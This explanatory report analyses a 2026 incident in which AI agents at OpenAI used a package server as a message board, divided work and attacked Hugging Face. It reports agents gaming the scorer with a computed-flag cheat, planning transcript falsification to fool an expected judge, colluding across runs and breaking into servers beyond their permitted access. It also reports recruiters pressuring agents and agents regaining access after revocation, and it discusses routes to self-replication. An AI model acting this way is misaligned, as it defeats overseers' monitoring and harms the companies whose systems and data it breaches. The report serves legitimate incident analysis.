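# Can groups of AI agents coordinate covertly, divide work and rebuild after their access is revoked?

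## The claim and what it would mean for agents to come back

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads a task, issues a command, receives the result and chooses the next step. In 2026, news outlets reported that groups of agents had opened their own message boards, handed one another work and returned after engineers cut them off. Most of these reports stem from one incident at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's training and test systems left messages for each other on an internal server, and in July several hundred of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by three researchers from the AI safety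 groups METR and Redwood Research (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on the week that ended on 13 July.

### How the public met the claim

The first press accounts followed a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the return of the board, reporting that OpenAI's models "found a way to bring it back" after engineers shut it down. Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), published a day after the talk, focused more on the board's users, which "proved to be persistent" and started a new version.

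The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read both investigations and retold them as a history. He wrote that "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" arose at OpenAI, were wiped out and re-emerged "from the predecessor's ashes". He dated the first from May to 4 July, the second from 7 to 12 July and the third from 13 July. NDTV's *AI Agents Built Secret Society, Then Some Chose To "Sacrifice" Themselves* drew on Patel's essay but turned the civilizations into one secret society: "three times, it came back, each one smarter and bolder than the last." Patel's account has only two returns, and only the third group had a more capable model, since he attributes the first two to the same one. Similar language persisted into November, when Santos Paulo (2026) wrote in BBC Science Focus's *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* that "a community was born".

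Some of Patel's readers objected that programs have neither civilizations nor desires. He answered in an addendum that the agents called themselves a "collective", that more than a thousand of them had organised hierarchies and shared projects, and that nobody could make sense of such behaviour without words like intention and collaboration. That is a reasonable defence of "intention" and "collaboration", but a weaker one of "civilization". Civilizations outlive their members, so a reader who accepts the word has already accepted that something survived each wipe-out, which is the point in dispute.

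### Five claims in one

The popular story bundles together five claims, and each could be true or false without the others.

- A shared channel: agents that their developer meant to keep apart exchanged messages through something all of them could reach.
- Concealment: the agents hid that exchange, or what they did with it, from somebody.
- Division of work: the agents split a job into parts and built on one another's results, where a mere crowd would have done the same thing many times over.
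- Return after revocation: the developer withdrew the agents' access, by cancelling passwords, deleting the channel or stopping the agents, and agents afterwards communicated or acted again.
- Continuity of identity: the agents that acted afterwards were the same ones as before, in some sense that matters.

Agents can fill a board with shared answers without dividing any work, and they can divide work very efficiently on a board that every engineer in the company can read. A board can also reappear with none of its earlier participants. Writers who say that "they" came back usually assume, without arguing for it, that the new participants are the same as the old ones.

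### Two runs of one model

An invented example helps to separate the things that could persist. Suppose a developer tests a model by having it fill the gaps in tables of figures. The model consists of its weights, an enormous set of stored numbers that training has adjusted. Weights do nothing on their own. A computer has to load them and start a run, which is one agent's work on one task from launch to termination. On Monday the developer launches run A to complete a table of rainfall, and run B to complete a table of harvests. Both use the same weights, and so could ten thousand others. (A "training run" is something much larger, a whole course of training in which a model attempts a great many tasks.)

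Ordinary software around the model passes its commands to the tools and brings back the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing by another AI developer, uses the word "agent" for the model and this software working together. One model can therefore run any number of agents at once. According to OpenAI, it was training the model in May and set the agents their tasks. Forlini wrote that the model "spun out multiple iterations of itself" that month, which sounds as if the model chose to multiply.

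Runs A and B each work in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate a run from other runs and from the internet. Few sandboxes are completely sealed. Both runs need to install software, so the developer lets them reach a package server, which stores software for download, and gives them a credential (a password, token or key) to access it. OpenAI's package server was a service called Artifactory, and many of OpenAI's runs held the same credential by design.

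While run A works, the system records its actions and their outputs in a transcript. The transcript often includes the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. When the run ends, an automated program called a scorer decides whether it has passed. The scorer may check only the final table or may also examine the transcript, and run A cannot see which. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents at OpenAI in July wrongly expected their scorer to read their transcripts.

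Now suppose the rainfall file is missing. Run A uses its credential to leave a note on the package server asking for the file. Run B finds the note while fetching software and uploads a copy. The two runs now have a channel but still no shared memory. The same weights produced run A's note, but run B does not recall writing it. Run A may sign with a handle, a name it picks for itself, but any other run can type the same name. According to Nextgov, the OpenAI agents at one point considered adding signatures because they suspected an impostor among them.

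Developers meet this lack of memory in everyday work. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's explanation that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", and that agents on long projects need some way to bridge the gap. Written notes are one way, so work can continue for weeks even though no single run does. A handover of this kind took place on the July board, the main message board at OpenAI, which agents started on 8 July while they were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agent that opened the board passed a file of its research to a newer agent with the same task, which then directed much of the work. Patel compared the pair to Philip of Macedon and his son, Alexander the Great. The comparison is apt in that the second agent was separate from the first.

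### Four ways to come back

On Monday evening the developer finds the note, deletes it and cancels the credential. This withdrawal of access is called revocation. On Tuesday a new note appears on the package server. At least four sequences of events could explain it.

In the case of *continuation*, Run A never ended. The developer cancelled its credential but left it running, and it found another way in. Revocation failed in the plainest sense, because the same agent that lost access got it back. The remedy is to stop the runs as well as cancel their credentials. Forlini's persistent agents suggest continuation, which is probably what most people picture when they hear that something returned after a shutdown.

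In *reinvention*, the developer did stop Monday's runs, A and B, and neither acted again. On Tuesday it launched run C, with the same weights, a similar task and another missing file, and run C thought of using the package server on its own. Revocation had not changed the weights or the circumstances that produced the first note, and the developer combined them again. Cancelling credentials only delays reinvention until the next launch. Preventing it permanently requires changing the model, the task or the surroundings.

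If run A's note earned it a better score during training, the training process may have adjusted the weights in favour of leaving notes. Run C would then start with a stronger tendency to leave notes, even without receiving any message from run A. This could have happened at OpenAI. According to its report, the agents that opened the July board used a model whose training had overlapped with the first board, the messages that agents exchanged on the package server from May to early July. The model was unreleased, and OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also used it.

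In *inheritance*, run C finds something from run A that the developer missed when revoking access, such as a second copy of the note, a script or a key that still works, and picks up where run A stopped. Run C does not need run A's weights, since a different model can read the same files. OpenAI describes an example from 19 July, when agents built on another internal model recovered material from earlier runs and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. To prevent inheritance, engineers have to find and remove what earlier runs stored and replace every key those runs could have seen. Patel's image of a civilization rising from ashes fits this history best, if the ashes stand for the files that earlier runs left behind.

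In the *self-replication* history, Run A copied the model's weights to a machine outside the developer's control and started the model there. In the three other histories, the developer can still lock the weights away as a last resort, because nobody can start a run without them. By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly done this with the family of models involved and shut down all work with them. Once a working copy exists elsewhere, the developer can no longer stop every run by locking the weights away or cancelling credentials.

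Patel raised this last possibility himself. He thought the public evidence was consistent with agents having taken their own weights out of OpenAI, though he doubted that they had. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon replied that the machines the agents took over were separate from those with access to the weights, and Patel deferred to him on the details. NDTV came close to asserting self-replication when it reported that the agents built "a version of themselves" that could keep restarting on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI describes a control script on those servers, a small program that collected instructions from the agents and sent back results. A script that restarts can be a serious nuisance to the server's owner, but it contains no model.

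One episode can combine several of these histories. When a company launches thousands of runs at a time, some may survive a cut-off, some may arrive at the old idea independently, and others may find material left behind. Nextgov's wording, that the models found a way to bring the board back, fits all of these histories except self-replication, which would not be needed for an internal board to return. Each cut-off at OpenAI therefore has to be examined separately.

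### Secret, unnoticed or merely unauthorised

A second distinction is between a channel that agents have concealed and one that people have not noticed, since "secret" and "covert" can describe either. Run A's note was in plain English, in a folder that any engineer could open. If no engineer opens that folder for a month, the note stays secret in effect, but run A did nothing to hide it. Run A would be concealing the channel if it disguised the note as a piece of software or asked run B to delete it after reading.

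People can also notice a channel and misjudge it. On 27 June OpenAI staff traced unusual network activity to agents that were using the package server as an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the board or its significance. One agent in Patel's selection called the July board "a covert mailbox among agents". That shows how the agent classified what it had found, but doesn't establish whether any agent had taken steps to keep people out.

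Concealment also means hiding from someone or something. An agent may try to fool a scorer without thinking about the engineers who could read its transcript. Wijk and colleagues report that wherever agents wrote out their reasons for manipulating transcripts, their target was the automated scorer, never a human reader.

### Collusion and permitted cooperation

Companies sell AI agents that talk to each other and divide work. OpenAI trains its leading models to launch helper agents, delegate to them and exchange information through a purpose-built tool. Forlini describes a version of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, in which four named agents debate and check one another's facts. She also reports that Hugging Face runs public spaces where people can send their agents to collaborate over a shared message board. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told her he was "not so surprised" by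 what OpenAI's agents had done.

Collusion differs from such teamwork in that the developer did not intend it. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a September 2026 investigation into agents that posted on a German wiki, defines collusion as agents cooperating to gain an advantage on their task in a way their developers or users did not intend. By this definition, runs A and B colluded if the developer wanted to measure what each could do alone, but did nothing wrong if the developer had told them to help each other, though their notes could be identical in both cases.

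On the July board, some agents with the same task teamed up to cheat on it, and others teamed up to solve it as the test required. Under the definition, both groups colluded, because OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another and a joint solution spoils a test of individual ability as much as a stolen one does.

The definition also doesn't require that agents know they are breaking a rule. Wijk and colleagues note that agents on the July board may have interpreted other agents' requests as instructions, and a researcher they spoke to pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent could in principle collude in good faith, but these agents' chains of thought contain many remarks that what they were doing was out of bounds.

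## The first message board in OpenAI's training runs, May to July 2026

Almost everything outsiders know about the first board comes from OpenAI. Its technical report covers the period in about two pages, and a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds a few lines of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the May and June training runs or check OpenAI's statements about them, though they did ask to see one transcript from 26 June. OpenAI's account may also be incomplete. According to Fortune (2026), the company apparently decided not to disclose the agents' posts on a German wiki from the same weeks.

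### A stray file and a request for help

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) used the video of the Black Hat talk to date the start of the events to 7 May, when OpenAI began training an experimental, unreleased model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet to complete. The task referred to several Google Drive documents, which the agent could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to break into the package server, one of the few tools it could reach, to get internet access. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the server while making it. OpenAI describes this file as incidental and does not suggest that it was meant for anyone.

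The first real message followed four days later, in another training run. An agent needed a protein database file that it could not access. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and that a note on the package server might reach that agent. In the chain of thought that OpenAI published, the agent doubted this would work ("but likely no"), but it posted a note anyway: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

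OpenAI does not say whether anyone supplied the file. A second agent in the same experiment also lacked it but did have internet access. On 13 May, after several failed searches, that agent tried to find the file on Hugging Face using a user's credential that was already exposed online. The same day, other agents exploring the package server began finding similar notes. They added their own requests and, according to Nextgov's report of the talk, agents in separate experiments answered one another.

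The list of dated events at the end of OpenAI's technical report does not quite match this account. It dates the first file that any agent wrote to the server to 20 April, more than two weeks before the spreadsheet task, but does not say what the file contained. The earliest two-way exchange in the list took place on 17 June on a second copy of the package server, although the body of the report describes agents exchanging messages from mid-May. Both can be true if the June entry concerns only the second server. In that case, OpenAI has given no date for the first reply on the original server, and has documented the requests better than the conversation that followed.

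### Why the agents could post, and why they did

Agents could post without breaking in, because the shared credentials for installing software also let them create files that other agents could read. Runs in many sandboxes used the same server, and an agent browsing its file listings could see what earlier agents had left. The sandboxes kept agents isolated only until one thought of leaving a message on the server for another to find.

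An agent has little reason to look for a workaround when its task can be solved as intended. OpenAI says that it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the scale of training make it hard to guarantee that every task can be solved that way. Some agents that met such a fault found a way around it and were rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site so that the time of the last update showed a particular value, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of its computing environment, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more frequent over part of a training run that helped produce the internal research model behind most of the July activity.

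The habit of asking other agents for help probably had a different origin. OpenAI believes that agents picked it up while training with its official collaboration tool and carried it over to tasks where the tool was switched off. In its training records, OpenAI found rare cases of agents communicating through shared systems, and these tended to unfold in the same way. One agent wrote a note into a shared system, often as a memory aid or to test what the system would accept. Another agent found the note, inferred that other agents were present and started using the system to communicate. OpenAI gives a hypothetical example in which an agent writes its answer to question 12 into a web address on a shared page and asks for the answer to question 19.

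The same review covered one of the internal research model's training runs. Total unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during that run, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation but does not prove it. The company reports no comparison with a model that had never trained with the collaboration tool, so it cannot say how often agents would have come up with the idea anyway.

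OpenAI also blames the internal research model's persistence. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI started training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, a month after the first request for a file. If this was the internal research model, as the description suggests, it had no part in starting the board, because other models had already left messages on the package server when it arrived.

### From requests to control of the server

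By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report says that they relied partly on information from the board, but its list of events dates the first clear case of agents explaining the technique to one another there to 26 June. According to the blog post, agents discovered ways onto the internet first and shared them afterwards. Agents may well have exchanged smaller clues in May, but OpenAI has quoted none, so it is uncertain how much the board contributed to the first escape. The date of that escape is also slightly uncertain, because the list gives both 26 May and 4 June as the date when agents first reached outside addresses of their choice through the server.

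Other agents got further on the same day by a different route. They were doing unrelated research and used a service through which OpenAI gave some agents controlled access to web pages. They found six exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, used them to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. One of their first requests through the relay was a Google search for a file they had been trying to download. They also asked for access to two restricted collections of test material. OpenAI has no evidence linking this episode to the July break-in and mentions no use of the message board in it. Agents could evidently get around their limits without a board, so its existence alone does not explain what happened later.

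The most serious step before July came on 26 June, when agents taking the ExploitGym test found a previously unknown flaw in the package server and obtained administrator credentials. Within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts. By 29 June they could run commands on the server, and until 4 July they used the board to share commands, results and credentials, which any agent that found the board could get.

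The transcript that Wijk and colleagues requested shows the agent that OpenAI believes was the first to gain administrator access discovering the board. In the investigators' paraphrase, the agent noticed that other agents with different tasks had made a bulletin board and were trying to help one another. In another passage, it appears to discuss instructions from a second agent, which it describes as coordinating.

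This transcript is independent evidence that the first board existed and that agents used it across different tasks. It also lends some support to Nextgov's report that some agents had begun to assign work, or had left scripts that let another agent continue where they had stopped. But it is only one transcript, and OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of agents or messages on the first board. The evidence for a shared channel in May and June is strong, but the evidence for an organised division of work is much weaker. Nothing published about these weeks is comparable to the records of the July board.

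Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity made the package server unavailable. OpenAI does not suggest that the agents intended this. The outage cut the agents off from a service they depended on and prompted engineers to get involved.

### What people at OpenAI noticed

Around 26 May, well before the outage, an internal team saw an agent taking part in the board and other instances of agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not say which team this was or what it did with the observation. The observation came about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, which was ample time to act, though less than the "months" in WIRED's account of the episode.

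The next warning came on 27 June, a day after agents had obtained administrator access, when a monitoring tool flagged systematic scanning of OpenAI's internal research network. The staff on call understood that the agents were using the package server as a route to other systems as well as a message board, but they let the test continue. OpenAI reports finding the unauthorised account and the other signs of an administrator-level break-in only on 5 July, after the outage, so the agents kept control of the server for another week.

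Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated both events as warnings that the company had missed. A letter to OpenAI published by US Rep. Casar's office added the 5 July alert and objected that the company had let its evaluations go ahead each time. This criticism is fair for May and June but less accurate for July, when OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and paused some evaluations, although it resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

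OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post says they "should have", and concedes that weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs of misbehaviour contributed to the incident. When WIRED asked why employees who knew of the board had not alerted the executives responsible for security, a spokesperson repeated the point about hindsight. The magazine also noted that OpenAI had not explained why its monitoring raised no alert until the day after the server went down.

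OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, answered critics on X in August. He wrote of the early July investigation, "To clarify, we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point." Other people in the company did know, so "we" must mean the leaders responsible for incident response.

The evidence that the coordination was covert is weaker. The agents wrote their messages in plain text, on a server that OpenAI ran, with credentials that OpenAI had given them. Two groups of employees came across the board, and neither is reported to have found it disguised. OpenAI later searched its training records for unauthorised communication by reading the agents' chains of thought, where the agents had discussed it openly. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face told Forlini that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". On this evidence, the first board went largely unnoticed,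 and when people did notice it, the news did not reach those who could have acted on it.

The evidence is also sparse. OpenAI's technical report quotes only one message from the first board, the request for the missing file, and nobody outside the company has published an examination of the rest. Agents that had administrator rights over the server in late June could have hidden a good deal. Only the surviving records, which OpenAI holds, could settle whether any of them tried.

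The leaders who took charge on 5 July thought they were dealing with a compromised server. They closed the known route to administrator access, withdrew the shared credential from new work and had the server rebuilt. As a side effect, the rebuild erased the message board.

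## How about 1,200 test agents divided their work in July 2026

Within a week after OpenAI rebuilt the package server, about 1,200 agents had used it to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues took these figures from a copy of the July board and about 1,300 transcripts, which together let them trace most messages to the agents that wrote them and follow a piece of work as it passed from run to run.

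### A test with many impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can turn a known security flaw into a working attack. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (*ExploitGym*, 2026) built it from 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. For each task, the agent receives the flawed software and an input that triggers the flaw. It must attack a separate copy of the program, called the target, and bring back a flag, which is secret data that no legitimate user could reach. An AI judge reads the transcript to check that the agent used the assigned flaw and not an easier one.

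The judge greatly affects the scores. In the original experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it had used a different flaw to capture the other 90. Wang and colleagues also describe a rarer pattern in which an agent decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for an entirely new way in. Researchers had already seen this behavior two months before the incident.

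Some of the assigned flaws can't be turned into a working attack. A flaw may crash a program without giving an attacker any control over it, and working attacks are so hard to build that nobody has a proven solution for every task. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that about 30 to 40% of the tasks, or some 270 to 360, are impossible with the assigned flaw. OpenAI counted only 198 that none of its models had ever answered correctly. The two figures may not be comparable, because OpenAI ran the test without the judge, so an agent could in principle answer an impossible task correctly by capturing its flag without using the assigned flaw.

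Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part. An agent with days to spend on a hopeless task had a reason to explore and the time to do it.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs, each in its own sandbox, and gave some a large enough computing budget to work for days. It has withheld the exact number of runs. Even on a low estimate, the 1,200 agents that joined the board were a small minority of those taking the test.

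### From a request for help to a handover

The agent that opened the July board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its target and its assigned flaw. Its task was one of the hopeless ones, because the target program discarded whatever the flaw produced and left nothing for an attack to use. The agent had noticed other agents using the same package server, and late on 8 July it left them a message saying that its flaw had "no consumer" and asking for ideas. It did not know that other agents had begun exchanging messages elsewhere on the server some hours earlier. Its own board soon attracted far more users than theirs.

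After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The first useful result came within an hour, when an agent called c03220 suggested that agents could calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. Another agent, V8SAME, later extracted its real flag and reported that the calculated one matched. Redwood Research described this as a universal cheat that the agents had developed within four hours.

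OpenAI had left out the judge described in the ExploitGym paper, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and passed. But they had read the paper and expected a judge to go through their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured with the assigned flaw. They described an agent that had seen its calculated flag as "poisoned", because they thought the judge would find where the flag first appeared. Most of what the agents did together over the next four days was an attempt to get past the judge they expected.

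On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the first message, a newer agent whose handle also began with PHASEONE (OpenAI has redacted the rest) introduced itself to PHASEONE10841. It had the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and it asked for the older agent's full notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted its notes to the board as an encoded file. The newcomer learned from them that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected one important piece of source code, and decided that it did not need to repeat the inspection.

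In this case the handover saved the second agent from repeating work. The first agent, PHASEONE10841, stayed active for some time afterwards and carefully reproduced another agent's results, while the newer agent took over most of the organising. Press accounts make the handover sound more complete than it was. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* calls the newcomer "the new boss" and describes the first agent as stepping aside as its budget ran down.

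### Assignments and further delegation

The successor concluded early that it should find a way to delegate instead of handling everything itself. Most of the assignments it gave served one of three plans for getting past the imagined judge: replacing the target with an easier program, altering transcripts, or interfering with the grading. A few early assignments were to find a legitimate solution to the successor's own task.

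Some of these assignments divided a problem quite precisely. In one, sent on the morning of 9 July, the successor listed the parts of a system that it would examine itself, suggested that a second agent take two other parts, and asked that agent to avoid duplicating work. Within an hour it had given a third agent a separate area and told it what the others were covering. By early afternoon the successor had sent 31 assignments, nine of them on this problem, and had asked two more agents to audit its findings.

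The successor sent hundreds of assignments over its lifetime. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on the board on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when it was less active and other coordinators had become more prominent. They call these shares uncertain because they come from comparing two different ways of identifying an assignment.

Agents that accepted work from the successor often passed parts of it on. Of 30 runs that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received an assignment from the successor, either directly or through another agent. Because the sample was small, the true proportion could be anywhere from about one in six to nearly one in two.

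The estimates support a smaller role for the successor than the blogger Policy Tensor (2026) describes in *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*. Policy Tensor argues that the successor led the whole swarm from this point on and compares the board to a "Big Man polity", a society organised around one dominant person. But even on the successor's busiest day, other agents sent about four in every five assignments, and the largest operation of the week had different coordinators.

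### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could help the board only if the agent running them was prepared to fail. An agent could see how the scorer worked only after submitting its answer, which ended its run. To learn whether a crashed target would come back in an easier form, an agent had to crash its own target, and it would almost certainly fail its task if the target did not return.

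An agent called 49903 found a way around the first difficulty. Before submitting, an agent could leave behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on 9 July. A few reports got through, but they showed little more than that something had read the flag. As 49903 neared its own deadline, it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the other agents, and it deleted its program.

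The successor read the early reports and revived the project. It put a series of agents in charge and told them to recruit others with little budget left. Every attempt the investigators found from 10 July failed. Early on 11 July, a recruiter brought in an agent called URI23816B, and about a dozen others offered it suggestions, files and corrections. After URI23816B submitted its answer, its program sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used that fragment to aim their own programs more precisely.

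This is probably the clearest example of divided work on the board. One agent had the idea, a second decided it mattered, others found a volunteer and improved its program, and the volunteer's run ended while getting the answer. A lone agent, however skilled, could not have done this, because its run would have ended before the result arrived.

Recruiters sometimes put heavy pressure on agents that hesitated. One agent had promised to crash its target and then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. The recruiter replied that the agent was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could "save hundreds". The agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in, but the investigators could not confirm that it went ahead. Another agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget. After others urged it on, it reasoned that its "own utility maybe already near zero" and called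 the sacrifice "rational".

As that remark suggests, many volunteers were giving up less than the word "sacrifice" implies. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left or believed the judge would disqualify them anyway. Volunteers still risked ending their runs early. On 9 July, an agent called 53927 agreed to try to force a restart of its computing environment and never reported back. Within minutes, other agents were telling everyone not to repeat the test, and 53927's transcript ends at about that point. That evening, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, just before another agent warned the board to abandon a different experiment. In the surrounding 16 hours, no more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute period. The investigators suspect that the experiment caused the shutdowns but did not confirm it.

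Policy Tensor argues that nearly identical agents could have sorted themselves into leaders, specialists and test subjects because earlier work on the board shaped what later arrivals did. The records support this, but they also show that the agents had important differences. Their tasks, arrival times and remaining budgets varied, and only some had seen their flags. The agent with a fresh budget and its predecessor's notes became an organiser, while agents with no time or prospects became test subjects.

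OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the agents to collaborate, and the agents may have taken requests from their peers as instructions. Policy Tensor's further claim, that nothing in the agents' training had prepared them to accept a self-appointed leader, is therefore doubtful.

### Mailboxes, owners and vetoes

Each message appeared as an entry in one long public list on the package server, which was not built for conversation and had no accounts, threads or private addresses. The agents made up for this with conventions for wording and filing their messages. Wijk and colleagues used automated text patterns to count how often the main conventions appeared up to 13 July. One message can count towards several conventions.

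| Convention | Messages | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed to or from a named agent | 24,778 | Strict pattern, so probably an undercount |
| Mailboxes | 19,504 | May include entries that agents filed in their own mailboxes |
| Coordination, such as claims, assignments, holds and vetoes | 3,810 | Misses assignments worded as replies or requests |
| Automated logs of restarts | 1,547 | Covers only a few logging systems |
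| Signed messages | 429 | All from 19 agents |
| Reports triggered by the scorer | 351 | Probably mostly false alarms |

Excluding files, only about 5% of the messages that the investigators could classify were explicit coordination. A little over half passed on information or ideas, and more than a quarter were questions or requests. By this measure, agents used the July board mainly to share findings and ask for help. But the 5% figure underestimates how much organising went on. For example, one assignment from the successor began with the agents' code for a reply, so the pattern would have counted it as information.

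Agents adopted the mailbox gradually. One agent created the first clear example on the evening of 9 July, after the main list had grown to 14 megabytes, and told another agent to leave a result there, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent, 23619E, faced the same overcrowding and apparently reinvented the mailbox without having seen the first. It posted instructions for its peers, and several hours later an agent with the same task left a message. Later that day a different agent found another agent's mailbox, noticed that the list inside was much shorter, and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. This is the earliest clear case the investigators found of an agent copying the idea.

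Under other conventions, an agent could declare itself the owner of a shared file or project. It could also use HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to tell them to proceed, and VETO to object to a proposed step. No software enforced these conventions, so they worked only when agents chose to follow them.

In one case the agents followed their rules carefully. A team had built an easier version of one of the test's programs and stored it on the package server. Only one agent, called B, was supposed to change the stored copy. The copy disappeared and B stopped answering. A teammate, D, had its own copy but was unsure whether to break the rule by replacing the missing file. It tested its copy, looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and waited for a veto. Nobody vetoed the plan, so D restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and agreed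 to hold off making changes itself.

In another case, an agent proposed a riskier step and promised to go ahead only if nobody vetoed it, but it allowed about 40 seconds for replies. That was too short for agents that read the board between other jobs. No objection arrived in time, and the agent took the silence as consent. Ownership rules also depend on agents knowing who posted each message. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's handle and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing their messages.

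### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began as a side project of the agents' effort to understand the scorer. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained records of another model taking a similar test, and asked on the board whether anyone had a login. An agent called 38148c took up the search. At about 09:40 UTC on 10 July, it posted working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left exposed online. OpenAI puts the number at 14. For the rest of the day, agents tried to open accounts, requested access to private datasets and dealt with refusals.

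Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, including credentials for the company's live systems. Within the next few hours, agents took on different jobs in the attack. An agent called CURRENT reproduced the result and posted its version for others to use. Another, MARB051, dropped a project aimed at the scorer, alerted other agents on the board and set up a place there to organise the new work. Agents that had been working on other projects began downloading private datasets.

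About a fifth of the agents on the board were involved when 38148c made its breakthrough. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been there for several hours soon joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. Most did not wait for orders. The investigators had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found a direct assignment or a division of labour among the reasons for only 25 of them. Nearly all also hoped to learn something about the scorer.

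According to OpenAI, the first agent to run a command of its own on a Hugging Face server, JAN183411, did so at 16:07 UTC that day. It became one of the main coordinators, along with an agent called LILY. They and several others assigned agents to "lanes", the agents' term for parts of the attack, such as reaching further servers, searching for credentials or retrieving data. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level control of several of the systems that manage Hugging Face's computers.

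OpenAI's own reconstruction independently supports this picture by showing that separate runs used what earlier runs had left for them. One run read a batch of results from compromised servers that another agent had obtained, without contacting the servers itself. Others downloaded and decrypted secrets that their peers had stolen and stored in public. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved, read ten rows of a protected dataset with a Hugging Face credential it took from the board, which another agent had obtained.

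The PHASEONE successor played only a minor part. It hoped Hugging Face's computers might also be supplying the targets for ExploitGym, and it asked other agents to look for a link. They found none, and it seems to have lost interest.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The investigators could not establish why. All 11 agents that they ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. Traffic on the board fell sharply, but the attack continued. OpenAI dates the theft of a private 731-megabyte test file to later on 12 July and the copying of Hugging Face's private source code to the early hours of 13 July. The remaining agents evidently no longer needed the coordinators, presumably because they could still use the credentials and tools that others had shared.

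Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. By then they had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One of the remaining agents posted on the board that its credential had stopped working and that it could no longer do its part of the work.

Some agents had already turned back to OpenAI's package server. By 03:06 UTC on 13 July they had a working attack on it, but according to OpenAI they waited for a signal from other agents before using it. They carried out the attack shortly before 09:00 and gained administrator access. Agents were still waiting for permission even though most of the earlier organisers, which had relied on that practice most, had gone by the time of the attack.

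### How much the division of labour achieved

The records show that agents on the July board repeatedly split up a problem, took different parts and worked from each other's results. If they had all done the same thing, they would have produced a lot of traffic but very few chains like the ones above. It is harder to tell whether the agents gained anything by dividing the work.

Wijk and colleagues credit the board with several milestones that they think a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. The agents built solvable versions of many impossible targets and stored them on the package server. They learned something about the scorer from runs that had already ended. They also built working tools for falsifying parts of a transcript, shared a more convenient route to the internet and, by 13 July, controlled the package server.

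The investigators are cautious about this judgement because, without further experiments, it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were, and some of the coordination may have distracted agents from their goals. The case is strongest for the experiments that ended the volunteer's run, since at least one other agent had to receive the result. It is weaker for the hacking, because a single capable agent with enough time might have managed some of it.

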